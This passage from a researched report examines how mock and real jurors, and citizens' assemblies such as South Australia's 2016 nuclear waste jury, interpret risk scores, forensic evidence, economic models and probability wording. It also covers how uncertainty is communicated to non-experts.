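In practice, experts often start from the risk score and adjust it. Scurich and Krauss tested how this affects jurors. Their 362 participants read about a man who had molested his three-year-old daughter and four-year-old stepdaughter. Some also read a risk score, an expert's opinion, or both. The expert gave no reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the score. The table shows how many participants voted to commit him.

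| | No score | Low-risk score | High-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical opinion | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Opinion: low risk | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Opinion: high risk | 87% | 85% | 92% |

Most people voted to commit him whatever they read. Even when the score and the expert both indicated low risk and the instructions required proof beyond reasonable doubt, 59% voted to commit him. The evidence still made some difference, since that rate was 30 points lower than among people who saw no risk assessment.

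Scurich and Krauss conclude that the commitment rate rises when an expert adjusts a risk score upwards but does not fall when the expert adjusts it downwards. They compare each adjustment with an expert who agrees with the score. After a low-risk score, the commitment rate was 59% if the expert agreed and 85% if the expert thought the risk was high. After a high-risk score, it was 92% if the expert agreed and 88% if not, a difference that could be chance. The asymmetry looks less clear in a comparison with groups who saw a score but no expert opinion. Relative to those groups, the rate was seven points higher after an upward adjustment and twelve points lower after a downward one, but with only about 40 people in each group, neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

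The participants also rated how acceptable the risk assessment was, on a scale from 0 to 10. It got 8.47 when the score was high-risk and 6.43 when it was low-risk, though the method was identical, and only those who voted to commit made this distinction. This again looks like motivated reasoning, although a person who is already convinced that a man is dangerous has some reason to doubt a test that puts him at low risk. The error may lie in the initial conviction. The mock jurors in *‘He seems odd’* put the likelihood that sexual offenders in general would reoffend at 66.3% on average, against recorded rates of 5% to 15%.

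Jurors have good reason to be wary when experts adjust risk scores. Scurich and Krauss describe a study of 100 real cases in which evaluators had adjusted nearly a third of the scores and made them less accurate overall, often by moving them in the wrong direction. In the appeal cases they reviewed themselves, every adjustment was upward. Jurors can assess an expert's reason for an adjustment, such as that the man is now bedridden, but an expert who says only "in my opinion, the risk is higher" gives them no reason to assess.

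### One score, two sides

Experts still have some choices under fixed rules, and they tend to choose in line with the side that is paying them. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred the ordinary comparison group and the five-year reoffending rate, and were more likely to report margins of error, while those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred the high-risk group and the ten-year rate.

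The choice of group alone can decide a case. A man with a score of 5 has a published five-year rate of 21.2% in the high-risk group but under 20% in the ordinary one. A jury with a threshold of 20% should therefore commit him if it uses the high-risk rate and release him if it uses the ordinary rate, even though both experts added up his points correctly.

Chevalier and colleagues suspect allegiance, meaning that experts drift towards the view of whoever hires them. But lawyers may instead hire experts who already hold the view they want, as Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* notes. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and the result for the jury is the same either way. Evaluators employed by state agencies, who might seem neutral, reported practices closer to those of the prosecution's experts.

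Sensing this would give jurors a good reason to discount the score, but it does not explain what Texas jurors did. In most of the trials, they heard only the state's experts, whose figures are more likely to be too high than too low, so a suspicious juror should have thought the man less dangerous than the score implied.

### Bullets, fingerprints and error rates

Juries also hear computed evidence about the past, such as whether a particular gun fired a bullet. As with forecasts, jurors cannot inspect the method and must decide how far to believe it.

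In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) had 569 people read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only link to the defendant was a bullet. A firearms examiner compared the bullets by eye. For about half of the participants, an algorithm also compared them and gave a match score between 0 and 1. Adding the algorithm made no detectable difference to how reliable or scientific people found the evidence. Participants felt they understood the algorithm less well than the examiner's method. They showed no sign of mistaking the match score for the probability of guilt, which had been one of the researchers' worries.

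The experiment does not show that jurors are indifferent to algorithms. About 89% of participants rated the examiner's reliability in the top two of seven categories, which left little room for the algorithm to raise their opinion. The algorithm also always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment could not show which one jurors would believe if the two disagreed.

Such confidence in examiners looks excessive. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a recent proficiency test in which examiners declared a match for nearly 20% of the pairs that did not match. If that false-positive rate held in real cases, a declared match would multiply the odds that the gun fired the bullet by at most five (1 divided by 0.2). A juror who started at even odds should then be no more than 83% sure that it did. Scurich and Albright also identify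 weaknesses in the design of such tests, so the true rate could be well above or below 20%.

Jurors may have trouble using even a suitable number. Rogers and Vanderplas cite an experiment by Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich on a fingerprint program that reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed similarity is if the prints have the same source than if they do not. The researchers varied this ratio from 10 to 100,000, but the participants' estimates did not differ significantly. If a juror's initial odds that the prints are the defendant's are 1 to 100, a ratio of 10 should raise the probability to about 9%, and a ratio of 100,000 should raise it to 99.9%.

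This is better evidence of neglect than anything from the Texas trials. The participants were estimating a probability, so their view of the harm should not have affected their estimates, and the researchers had set the numbers themselves.

Familiarity with a technique seems to matter more. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020) compared how 897 mock jurors responded to testimony about fingerprints and testimony about a new way of comparing voices. The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high with fingerprints. Caution about a new method is sensible, but the bullet examiners' results suggest that familiarity is a poor guide to accuracy.

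### Evidence from AI

Few experiments have tested AI evidence on jurors. The largest is reported in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025). About 3,500 people in Japan, where lay and professional judges decide sentences together, chose between prison and a suspended sentence for a killer. A judge recommended one sentence and an AI recommended the other. Participants' choices did not depend on which of them had recommended prison, even when the defendant was a woman who had killed her violent husband, a case in which the researchers expected people to trust the human more.

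Watamura and colleagues conclude that people may give AI opinions as much weight as judges'. But participants who ignored both opinions could have produced the same result, and the experiment cannot rule this out because the AI and the judge always disagreed and no group decided without advice. Sentencing is also largely a question of values, so the result may not apply to forecasts. In the first experiment, the main analysis excluded the 948 of 1,735 participants who got at least one question about the case wrong.

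Two smaller sources conflict. American public defenders interviewed for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) described judges and jurors who saw forensic software as a kind of magic and did not question it. The defenders have lost cases to such software, so they have both relevant experience and a grievance. In *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student project, mock jurors lost confidence in an expert witness when they learned that the expert had used AI. Both findings could be true if jurors trust a program that seems to be an established forensic tool but think less of a person who uses a machine in place of their own judgment. No experiment seems to have tested this explanation.

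An AI system that explains itself may persuade jurors more than a score alone would. In *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors heard an expert testify about DNA, and each extra point of satisfaction with the explanation was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a verdict in line with the testimony. The explanation may have persuaded them, or jurors who already agreed with the expert may have liked the explanation more. If explanations do persuade, a language model could influence juries for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. How much of this evidence juries hear will depend partly on admissibility rules. A proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for experts, according to NCSC's *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*.

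### How far to trust a mock jury

Experimenters can give hundreds of mock jurors the same case and change only the score, which no survey of real jurors can do. Their results are therefore good evidence that a score *can* change people's beliefs, but much poorer evidence of how much it does so in a trial. *'He seems odd'* presented the score in a short written report, with no lawyer to attack it, followed immediately by a question that invited people to use it. The Texas jurors heard theirs from a witness, among testimony about the man's crimes.

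Mock jurors also differ from real ones. Rogers and Vanderplas note that people who take online surveys may not resemble eligible jurors and that no lawyer has had a chance to reject them. Researchers then drop participants who fail attention checks, which can make the results look better than they should. Courts have no equivalent way to remove jurors who stop listening. In *‘He seems odd’*, including the dropped participants raised the average estimate after the score from 25.6% to 31.7%.

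Most importantly, the participants in these experiments decided alone. Jurors deliberate together, so one who understood the score could explain it to the other eleven, and one who distrusted it could persuade them to distrust it too. A 59% vote among individuals therefore does not show how many juries would commit the man.

Some researchers now use language models as mock jurors, which is cheap and can be repeated as often as needed. NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts* describes one such study, which repeated an experiment on firearms testimony. Unlike the human participants, the models never convicted when the evidence was inconclusive. That may be the better response to such evidence, but it makes the models a bad substitute for people in research on how juries behave. A more useful experiment would have groups of twelve people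 watch the same recorded trial, with only the score changed, and deliberate to a verdict.

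## What have citizens' assemblies done with expert models?

Members of a citizens' assembly usually have more time than jurors and can sometimes choose their own witnesses, but they still depend on other people to pick and explain a model. In South Australia in 2016, about 330 residents considered a nuclear waste project. A consultancy had forecast that it would earn the state tens of billions of dollars, but two-thirds of the residents opposed the project under any circumstances. Their doubts about the forecast were mostly sound, but those doubts alone did not justify ruling the project out entirely.

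### How a model reaches an assembly

Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households and ask for volunteers. They then draw a group of volunteers that matches the population in traits such as age, sex and where people live. The members question witnesses, discuss the evidence at small tables with a facilitator, draft recommendations and usually vote on them.

Carson (2017), in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, describes a day when this worked well. Jurors spent an hour in groups of seven telling each other what they had learned, then moved to new tables and repeated the exercise. Small groups wrote down the best arguments for and against the project. The jurors sorted these into themes, and each small group drafted a page on one point.

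Other people make most of the choices about the model before members start talking. A government or commission hires the modellers, who choose the scenarios. The organisers then decide which results go into the briefing and, often, who presents them.

Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019. Its 108 members met in 2020, and four "expert leads" helped decide what they would hear. One was Chris Stark, then chief executive of the Climate Change Committee, whose modelling lay behind the UK's target of net-zero emissions by 2050. Stark was well placed to explain that modelling, but less obviously the right person to help choose its critics. The organisers also had a panel of academics check the briefings for accuracy and balance.

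### A price nobody had ever paid

The Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission (2016), which the South Australian government set up in March 2015, recommended that the state pursue facilities to store and bury used nuclear fuel from other countries. The economic case came from a model by the engineering consultancy Jacobs and its partner MCM. In the main scenario, South Australia would take 138,000 tonnes of used fuel at A$1.75 million a tonne, for about A$241 billion in revenue, and the project would cost about A$145 billion over its life.

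Nobody could judge this forecast by a track record, because no country had ever run such a business. The modellers estimated the price from what other countries might spend on burying their own waste, assuming those countries would pay about as much to avoid the job.

After the jury's verdict, a committee of the state parliament received a review of the model by specialist consultants, Nuclear Economics Consulting Group's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016). The review calculates the profit per tonne at the three prices the modellers had considered. In the table, "royalty" means the money the project would pay into a state wealth fund.

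| Price per tonne (A$ million) | Profit before royalty (A$ million) | Profit after royalty (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1.447 | 1.054 |
| 1.75 | 0.697 | 0.417 |
| 1.00 | −0.053 | −0.220 |

Before the royalty, the large profit the modellers forecast would become a loss if the real price turned out to be below about A$1.05 million, 40% less than their main estimate. A juror who could not audit the model could still see this by asking whether anyone had ever paid the estimated price and what would happen if they paid less.

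### The jury and its economists

The government asked for a citizens' jury, which is normally a citizens' assembly of 20 to 40 people. A first jury of 52 chose the issues that the state should discuss. A second jury, usually described as having 350 members (Carson counts 328), met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016 to decide under what conditions, if any, the state might take in other countries' nuclear waste.

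The jurors voted on which witnesses to call. Blandy (2016), one of the witnesses they chose, reports in *Clear-headed citizens' jury refused to be dazzled* that all four of the jury's choices for the session on economics opposed the project. DemocracyCo, the company running the jury, added a fifth witness, Tim Johnson, who had managed the modelling at Jacobs.

Blandy told the jurors that the price was a guess, since there was no world market in high-level nuclear waste. He added that, on the Commission's own figures, the project could easily lose money. Richard Denniss, chief economist at the Australia Institute think tank, asked why other countries would not compete if the profits were so large. Barbara Pocock, an economist at the University of South Australia, warned that costs could easily overrun on a project 20 times the size of the one Finland was building. Mark Diesendorf, an environmental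 scientist, said the proposal had not dealt properly with its financial risks.

The jurors directed most of their questions to Johnson. Blandy writes that Johnson had agreed in an earlier session that the proposal needed a lot more work. The jury's report also records Johnson's comment that the model left out the cost of accidents.

The majority's report named the four opponents and followed their arguments closely. It said that the forecast income was "based on assumptions with little support", that competitors were already appearing and that nobody had tested the market. It also objected that Aboriginal people had not consented, that the jurors did not trust the government to regulate the industry, and that accidents were inevitable. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*, the other third of the jury supported pursuing the project under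 certain conditions.

### Were the jurors right about the forecast?

The lay jurors and the specialist consultants largely agreed about the weakest part of the forecast. The consultants' review is a useful check because it is dated five days after the verdict, so the jurors could not have copied it. It calls the estimates of what other countries would pay "overly general and optimistic". Some of those countries might prefer to leave their used fuel in storage for decades, which the review describes as safe and inexpensive in many cases. The review also finds that the model's simplifications tended to understate things that could raise costs or lower prices.

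The consultants and the jury disagreed about what should follow. The consultants thought the model was good enough for deciding whether the idea was worth considering, but not for deciding whether to commit to it. They also pointed out that it left out some benefits, such as jobs and taxes. In its report, the jury treated the lack of market testing as a reason to spend nothing more on investigation. Taken alone, that reasoning seems backwards, since an unknown price is a good reason to investigate.

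It makes more sense if asking is expensive. RenewEconomy's *Bias of SA Nuclear Royal Commission finally exposed*, an article by a Friends of the Earth campaigner, cites estimates that the state would have to spend between A$600 million and A$2.4 billion before it earned anything. If the preparation cost A$1 billion and a successful project were worth A$10 billion in today's money, the state should go ahead only if the chance of success were above 10%. But the state could find out whether customers existed without spending most of that money. The Commission had recommended approaching possible client countries early on, and the consultants agreed.

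The jury's other grounds could still justify the verdict. A better estimate of the price would not matter to a juror who believes that the state must not bury nuclear waste against the wishes of Aboriginal people, or to one who thinks, as many of the jurors did, that the present generation has no right to make such a decision for later ones.

Because the report gives these reasons together, nobody can tell how much the forecast mattered. The organisers could have found out by asking each juror privately how they would vote if the profits were certain, and then if Aboriginal communities agreed. A juror who still voted no in both cases would have been rejecting the project for reasons that no economic model could change. If many jurors had switched to yes when told to assume the profits, the forecast would have been decisive, and more work on it would have been worth the money.

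### The modellers' ties to an advocacy group

Just before the jury's last weekend, the press reported that two of the model's authors had a stake in the idea. SBS News' *Nuclear dump modelling biased* names them as Charles McCombie and Neil Chapman, president and vice-president of the Association for Regional and International Underground Storage (Arius), which promotes nuclear waste sites that several countries share. The business case had six authors, but the RenewEconomy article says that these two wrote it and doesn't mention the other four.

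McCombie and Chapman did have ties to Arius. Both give it as their affiliation in *Multinational Repositories* (2021), and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' short biography, *Charles McCombie*, lists McCombie as its executive director. Kevin Scarce, who led the Royal Commission, replied that there would be a conflict of interest only if the two had been the commission's sole source of information. Pocock answered, in remarks quoted by RenewEconomy, that the economic case was a "one quote" situation, like hiring a builder without getting a price from a second one.

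Pocock has the stronger argument about the profits, since the Commission's other sources did not include a rival model. But a forecaster's interest in a project is a reason to check the forecast, and doesn't show how wrong it is. People who want a project to go ahead might be expected to overestimate what customers will pay, and the consultants did find the model optimistic about this. But the model also left out the jobs and taxes, which such people would not be expected to do.

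McCombie had also spent 20 years as technical director of the Swiss body responsible for nuclear waste. In a field this small, many of the people who know enough to build a model will have spent their careers promoting what it forecasts. The Commission could have used their knowledge and also hired a second team with no such ties. If it had told the jurors about Arius at the start, they could have questioned Johnson about it on the first weekend instead of reading about it before the last one.

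### Who chose the witnesses, and who chose the jurors?

Both sides accused the process of bias. InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) reported claims that the organisers had interfered with the jurors' choice of witnesses, and RenewEconomy's article says DemocracyCo added three people, all in favour of nuclear power, without telling the jurors. Nigel McBride, head of the business group Business SA, said small organisations with "very strong negative agendas" had skewed the process. He also said the jurors had too little time to understand a complex subject and so defaulted to fear.

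The example of the economics panel suggests that both complaints had some merit. When a whole assembly votes on witnesses, a modest majority can take every place. If 60% of jurors prefer sceptics, 40% prefer supporters, and each juror votes for their own side's four candidates, all four winners will be sceptics. Adding Johnson was therefore sensible, because without him nobody on the panel could have answered for the model, but it was a mistake to add witnesses in a way that let jurors suspect a trick.

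The jurors should therefore also have given little weight to the fact that four experts agreed. If jurors chose them because they were known opponents, they would have agreed whether or not the project was a good one, so their agreement is no better as evidence than that of Goldman's blind follower. But the jurors could still give weight to the experts' arguments, because anyone could check that there was no market price, and the modellers' side did not claim there was one.

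An assembly could avoid the problem by filling places in proportion to votes, which in this example would give the sceptics three of the five places. Or it could let supporters and opponents each name half the witnesses. Both methods give a place to a fringe view with enough votes, and neither guarantees that anyone on the panel understands the model. Either way, the modeller should probably attend, along with someone who has looked for faults in the model and isn't paid by either side.

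The choice of jurors is harder to settle. A minority of the jury pointed out that the organisers had announced the question before asking for volunteers, which could have attracted people with strong views. If, hypothetically, the state were evenly divided and 6% of opponents but only 3% of supporters accepted the invitation, two-thirds of the volunteers would be opponents before they heard any witnesses. Neither matching the volunteers to the population by age and sex nor inviting more people would correct this.

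Carson works for the newDemocracy Foundation, which oversaw the jury's design, and defends the recruitment as remarkably free of skew. About 5% of the jurors held strong views, which Carson says is comparable to the wider community, but Carson adds that activists are perhaps bound to join a jury on such a subject. A representative jury can still come under pressure from a faction. Late in the process, some jurors put red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no, and the organisers noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated.

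Climate Assembly UK partly solved this problem by matching its members to the population by how worried they were about climate change, as well as by age, sex and other characteristics. If the South Australian organisers had done the same with attitudes to nuclear waste, McBride's complaint would have been easier to confirm or dismiss.

### Was the task too technical?

The jury's treatment of the price is good evidence that the subject was not beyond lay people. Carson goes further and argues that the final report showed insight that neither the A$7.2 million Royal Commission nor 40,000 online comments had produced. Blandy praises the jurors' courage and common sense. Both have reasons to think well of the result, since Carson's organisation oversaw the process and the jury sided with Blandy.

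Carson is more persuasive on what went wrong, because those points are admissions. The government allowed six months for a public consultation that needed about two years. On the first day, speakers explained how the Royal Commission had worked instead of what the state would build. The official leaflets read like advertisements for the project and made many jurors suspect, before they arrived, that the government had made up its mind. Sessions on the second-to-last day ran late and took time meant for writing the report.

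The jury's size made it worse. There were too many jurors to fit in one room, so the economists had to give three separate sessions. Carson also believes that people in larger groups have less incentive to read. With hindsight, Carson would have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days, each with its own witnesses, and then brought them together. If all seven had distrusted the price after hearing different experts, that would have been much better evidence of a robust verdict than a single vote of 328 people who had all heard the same five.

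The government never formally tested how much weight the verdict would carry. According to Blandy, Premier Jay Weatherill called it one more piece of evidence for the cabinet to consider. *Standing Strong* (2018), a campaigners' history, reports that the leader of the opposition and McBride both soon declared the project "dead", and *Reclaiming the normative power of law* (Law Society Journal, 2025) confirms that the project eventually lost political support.

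### The residents who helped build a model

Pickering, a town in North Yorkshire, flooded several times between 1999 and 2007. *Coproducing Flood Risk Knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes how between five and eight residents worked with a team of natural and social scientists for about a year. The residents helped shape a new model instead of judging a finished forecast. They brought photographs and memories of where the water had gone, and asked whether it could be held back before it reached the town. One of the scientists then wrote a model that the group could use to place small earth banks, called bunds, along the streams above Pickering and see how much they lowered a flood.

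The Ryedale residents could therefore question choices that an audience normally has to accept. Besides asking how confident the modeller was that a wall through the town would work, they could ask why the model covered only the town, have the modeller add the valley above it, and look at the results at the next meeting. Jurors in South Australia could ask Johnson whether the price was too high, but the model he was defending had been finished months earlier.

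In 2009 a publicly funded project called Slowing the Flow began in the hills above Pickering, and its partners later built a large flood storage area, planted trees and put leaky wooden dams in the streams. The town escaped flooding after very heavy rain at Christmas 2015. The measures reduced the peak flow by an estimated 15% to 20%, according to the project's own analysis. That estimate also has to come from a model, since nobody can observe how high the river would have risen without the measures. The residents' group deserves some of the credit, though foresters and officials were also pressing for such measures.

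The method is hard to scale up. At eight residents to a group, the South Australian jury would have needed 41 groups, each with its own modellers for a year. The people in Pickering were volunteers with a strong interest in floods, which made them good at finding gaps in a model but gave them no claim to speak for the county. They had also watched the river rise, while no resident of South Australia had comparable experience of the market for nuclear waste.

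A large assembly could still use part of the method by sending a few members to work with the modellers before the first full meeting. They could ask for extra scenarios, such as one in which a competitor halves the price, and tell the others which assumptions made the most difference. The other members would then have to trust these delegates, who might come to like the model after working on it.

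### Ireland, the Netherlands and Britain

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and a judge as its chair. It spent two weekends on climate change in 2017, heard from experts and voted for 13 recommendations. One, supported by 89% of the members, was a tax on greenhouse gases from farming. The members could discuss whatever they liked and change the wording of the proposals they voted on. But their recommendations did not have to add up to a set cut in emissions, so the members never had to use a model to choose between measures.

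In the Netherlands in 2021, more than 10,000 people took part in an online exercise on climate policy. Each participant saw a list of possible policies with their modelled effects and chose a package that would help to meet the national target. This made them face trade-offs that the Irish members could avoid. For example, someone who did not want a tax on driving had to make up the missing reductions with other policies.

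However, the participants had to take the modelled effects as given, whereas the Irish members could at least ask an expert where a number came from. If the website overstated what a driving tax would achieve, it misled all 10,000 participants in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel out as independent errors tend to. Having so many participants makes the exercise a better measure of what people prefer given those figures, but it adds no evidence that the figures are right.

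Climate Assembly UK combined some of the strengths of both. Its members discussed scenarios for the future of flying with experts, then recommended that passenger numbers should grow by no more than 25% to 50% by 2050, depending on how fast cleaner technology developed. Without new policies, the expected growth was about 65%. This seems a sensible way to use a forecast that nobody in the room can audit. The recommendation covered both fast and slow progress in technology, so the members did not have to decide whether the optimistic or the pessimistic forecast was right.

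In 2025 the Dutch held their own national climate assembly, in which 175 people chosen by lot considered how the country could eat, use goods and travel in ways that are better for the climate. Models can show which of these changes would reduce emissions most. The members' own judgment matters most in deciding which changes it would be fair to ask of people, because models cannot show that.

### Assemblies and AI forecasts

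No citizens' assembly appears to have based a recommendation on a forecast from an AI system. Organisers and researchers have used AI for other jobs, such as transcribing and summarising discussions, and drafting statements a group might agree on.

If an assembly uses an AI forecaster, the biggest difference may be who asks the questions. Jacobs chose its scenarios months before the jury met. A forecast that costs a few dollars and takes five minutes would let each table of jurors ask its own questions, such as how many countries would sign a contract by 2030 if a rival site opened first. That would give a large assembly a little of the freedom that the residents of Pickering had.

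An AI forecaster would not have made the forecast in South Australia reliable. AI forecasters have hardly any record on questions like the price of a service that nobody has ever sold, yet the jurors would have received a precise answer with a page of fluent reasons. Jurors who disliked the answer could also have reworded their question until they got one they preferred, so an assembly that lets members question an AI forecaster should keep a record of every question and answer that all members can see.

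## How should a forecast's uncertainty be put to non-experts?

A forecaster should usually give non-experts a number, say exactly what it refers to, and use words such as "likely" only alongside it. People understand numbers better than words, and in weather experiments they also made better decisions when given numbers. The results from jurors are less consistent, because a label such as "high risk" can influence them more than a percentage does.

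### What readers take "very likely" to mean

An assembly on climate policy will almost certainly come across the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the lowest and highest probability they thought its authors meant. Officially, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Only 3.1% of those who saw just the words gave a range entirely above 90%, compared with 6.0% of those who could click to see the official definitions. This test is strict, because a range fails if its low end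 is too low. But people's best estimates were also wrong, and always too close to 50%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of roughly 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%, although the IPCC uses it to mean more than 90%. Suppose an assembly should recommend a flood wall if the chance of a severe flood is above 80%. If the forecast called a severe flood "very likely" in the IPCC's sense, members who took that to mean 70% would wrongly reject the wall.

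Some participants saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma report that this raised the share of answers matching the official meaning from 27% to 40%. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the share for "very likely" roughly doubled, from 19% to 37%. Most people who saw the numbers still gave an answer that didn't match the official meaning. Budescu suspects that their own opinions influenced their answers. If so, some of them understood the sentence but doubted it, and a different format would not remove that doubt.

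Budescu would also like the IPCC to redefine its words to fit ordinary usage. About 40% of British and Australian answers matched definitions based on how Americans use the words, compared with 26% for the official definitions. Part of that gain comes from widening the range for "very likely", which makes it easier to match but tells the reader less. One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change, since policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the current terms. The lack of objections is weak evidence, because people who each attach a different number to "likely" cannot see the difference and so have no reason to object.

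Describing a probability in words can also affect whether people think experts agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments. In one, 481 British residents took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "a small possibility" about 19%. Yet 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In a later experiment, people inferred more agreement among scientists from "10–33%" than from "unlikely", though they were no more or less worried. An assembly that hears "unlikely" may therefore conclude that the experts are split when they all agree on a low figure.

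### One score in three formats

An evaluator who has scored a man on the Static-99R can correctly describe the result in several ways. The figures below are for ordinary correctional samples and come from the workbook by Helmus and colleagues.

| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Average risk | Well above average risk |
| Compared with a score of 2, near the middle of the range | 0.72 times the risk | 3.77 times the risk |
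| Known sexual reoffending within five years | About 3 in 100 men | About 18 in 100 men |

Only a frequency, such as the percentage of men with a given score who are known to reoffend, can be compared with a decision threshold. A juror who hears "well above average" doesn't learn how high the average is. "3.77 times the risk" also leaves out the baseline, and it sounds alarming until the juror learns that the rate for a score of 2 is only 4.6%. A percentile doesn't give the rate either. A man with a score of 6 scores higher than about 92% of the comparison group, but most men with his score have no known new offence within five years.

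Helmus and colleagues worry about the emotional effect of labels such as "well above average" and encourage evaluators to write "Level IVb" instead of the label or alongside it. Used alone, "Level IVb" would remove most of the label's meaning as well as its emotional effect.

Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes an experiment by Varela and colleagues (2014) with 211 people who had reported for jury duty. They read about an offender with a Static-99R score of 1 or 6, expressed as a risk category, as a multiple or as a reoffending rate. They rated, from 1 to 6, how likely he was to reoffend within five years, how dangerous he was and how strongly they supported the strictest supervision, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into one measure of risk. People rated the high-scoring man as clearly riskier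 when they were given categories. The difference was small with multiples and almost disappeared with rates.

A rating from 1 to 6 is not a probability, so this is weaker evidence for categories than it looks. A juror who calls even a 1% chance "likely", as about half of the surveyed Texas jurors did, could understand both rates and still score both men near the top of the scale. Nearly all of Varela's participants thought the man would probably reoffend, whatever they had read.

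When Batastini and colleagues asked former jurors to estimate risk, a percentage worked far better than a category alone. Categories seem to help jurors distinguish higher-risk men from lower-risk ones, while percentages seem to help them judge how high the risk is. A jury deciding whether a risk exceeds a threshold needs the percentage, but it can be given the category too. Palo Alto University reports that former jurors who heard only the category overestimated the risk, while those who also heard the percentage and a plan for managing the risk did not.

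In the same experiment, people overestimated the risk in every format when the researchers asked about a period other than the one the expert had used. If jurors must decide whether a man will ever reoffend but get only a five-year rate, they will have to guess the lifetime risk, and they will probably guess too high.

### Fifteen in a hundred

Some researchers prefer natural frequencies (counts of cases, such as "15 in 100 men") to percentages. Counts help most when people have to combine several numbers. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from breast cancer screening, where the question is how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. About 1% of women have the disease, the test detects 90% of cases, and it gives a false positive for 9% of healthy women.

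Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of 98 positive tests are correct, or about 9%. In a study that Padilla and colleagues cite, 79% of gynaecologists got such a question wrong when it used percentages, and 87% got it right after training in how to turn percentages into counts, though the training itself may explain some of the improvement. A jury faces the same kind of calculation when an expert testifies that a tool "identifies 90% of reoffenders".

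A lone forecast of 15% requires no calculation, so stating it as "15 in 100" helps less than it would if people had to calculate with it. The count may also make people take the risk more seriously than the percentage would. Its main advantage for a lay body is that it prompts members to ask "100 of what?", and the speaker then has to name the comparison group and the period.

Pictures can help too. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 reviews of research on explaining risk, most of them about health. It found that bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small figures, some of them shaded) improved understanding, and that numbers worked better than words, though a combination might be best. But in Batastini's experiment, a bar chart and a medical example added nothing to the plain percentage.

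### Decisions with and without a probability

Most of these experiments measured what people understood. Understanding may not change what people do, as Batastini's former jurors showed in the sentences they chose. The best evidence that a format improves decisions comes from research on weather forecasts by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her co-workers.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation written under Joslyn, uses a game in which players keep a town's roads free of ice. Each night they can pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature falls to 32°F or below. Salting costs less on average when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or 16.7%.

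Suppose the forecast is 34°F. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the chance of freezing is about 16%. Leaving the roads unsalted then costs $952 on average, slightly less than the salt. If the standard deviation is 3 degrees, the chance is about 25%, the average cost is about $1,500, and the player should salt. Someone who sees only "34°F" can't tell whether salting is the better choice.

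Across LeClerc's experiments, people consistently made better decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Padilla and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of the game, players who saw the chance of freezing also trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature. Joslyn (2021) adds in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that people don't need higher education to benefit.

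These results are probably close to the best case. Players in LeClerc's first experiment had 120 nights and saw the temperature after each one, while a jury decides once, without feedback. LeClerc also describes an earlier study in which players gained nothing from seeing the probability when it was low but still high enough to justify salting. A commitment jury most needs the probability in such cases, for example when the risk of reoffending is 15% and the threshold is 10%.

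One alternative is to tell people what to do without giving the probability. But then whoever gives the advice chooses the threshold for acting, and people may not follow the advice anyway. As Hurricane Ike approached the American coast in 2008, 40% of residents ignored orders to evacuate, despite warnings of "certain death". A jury might do better to write down its own threshold first and then compare the forecast with it, so that 15% doesn't feel negligible just because it is well below 50%.

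### Does a range cost trust?

Experts often fear that admitting doubt will make people stop believing them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Adding a numerical range to a figure lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it (0.03). Stating in words that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its producers by 0.21.

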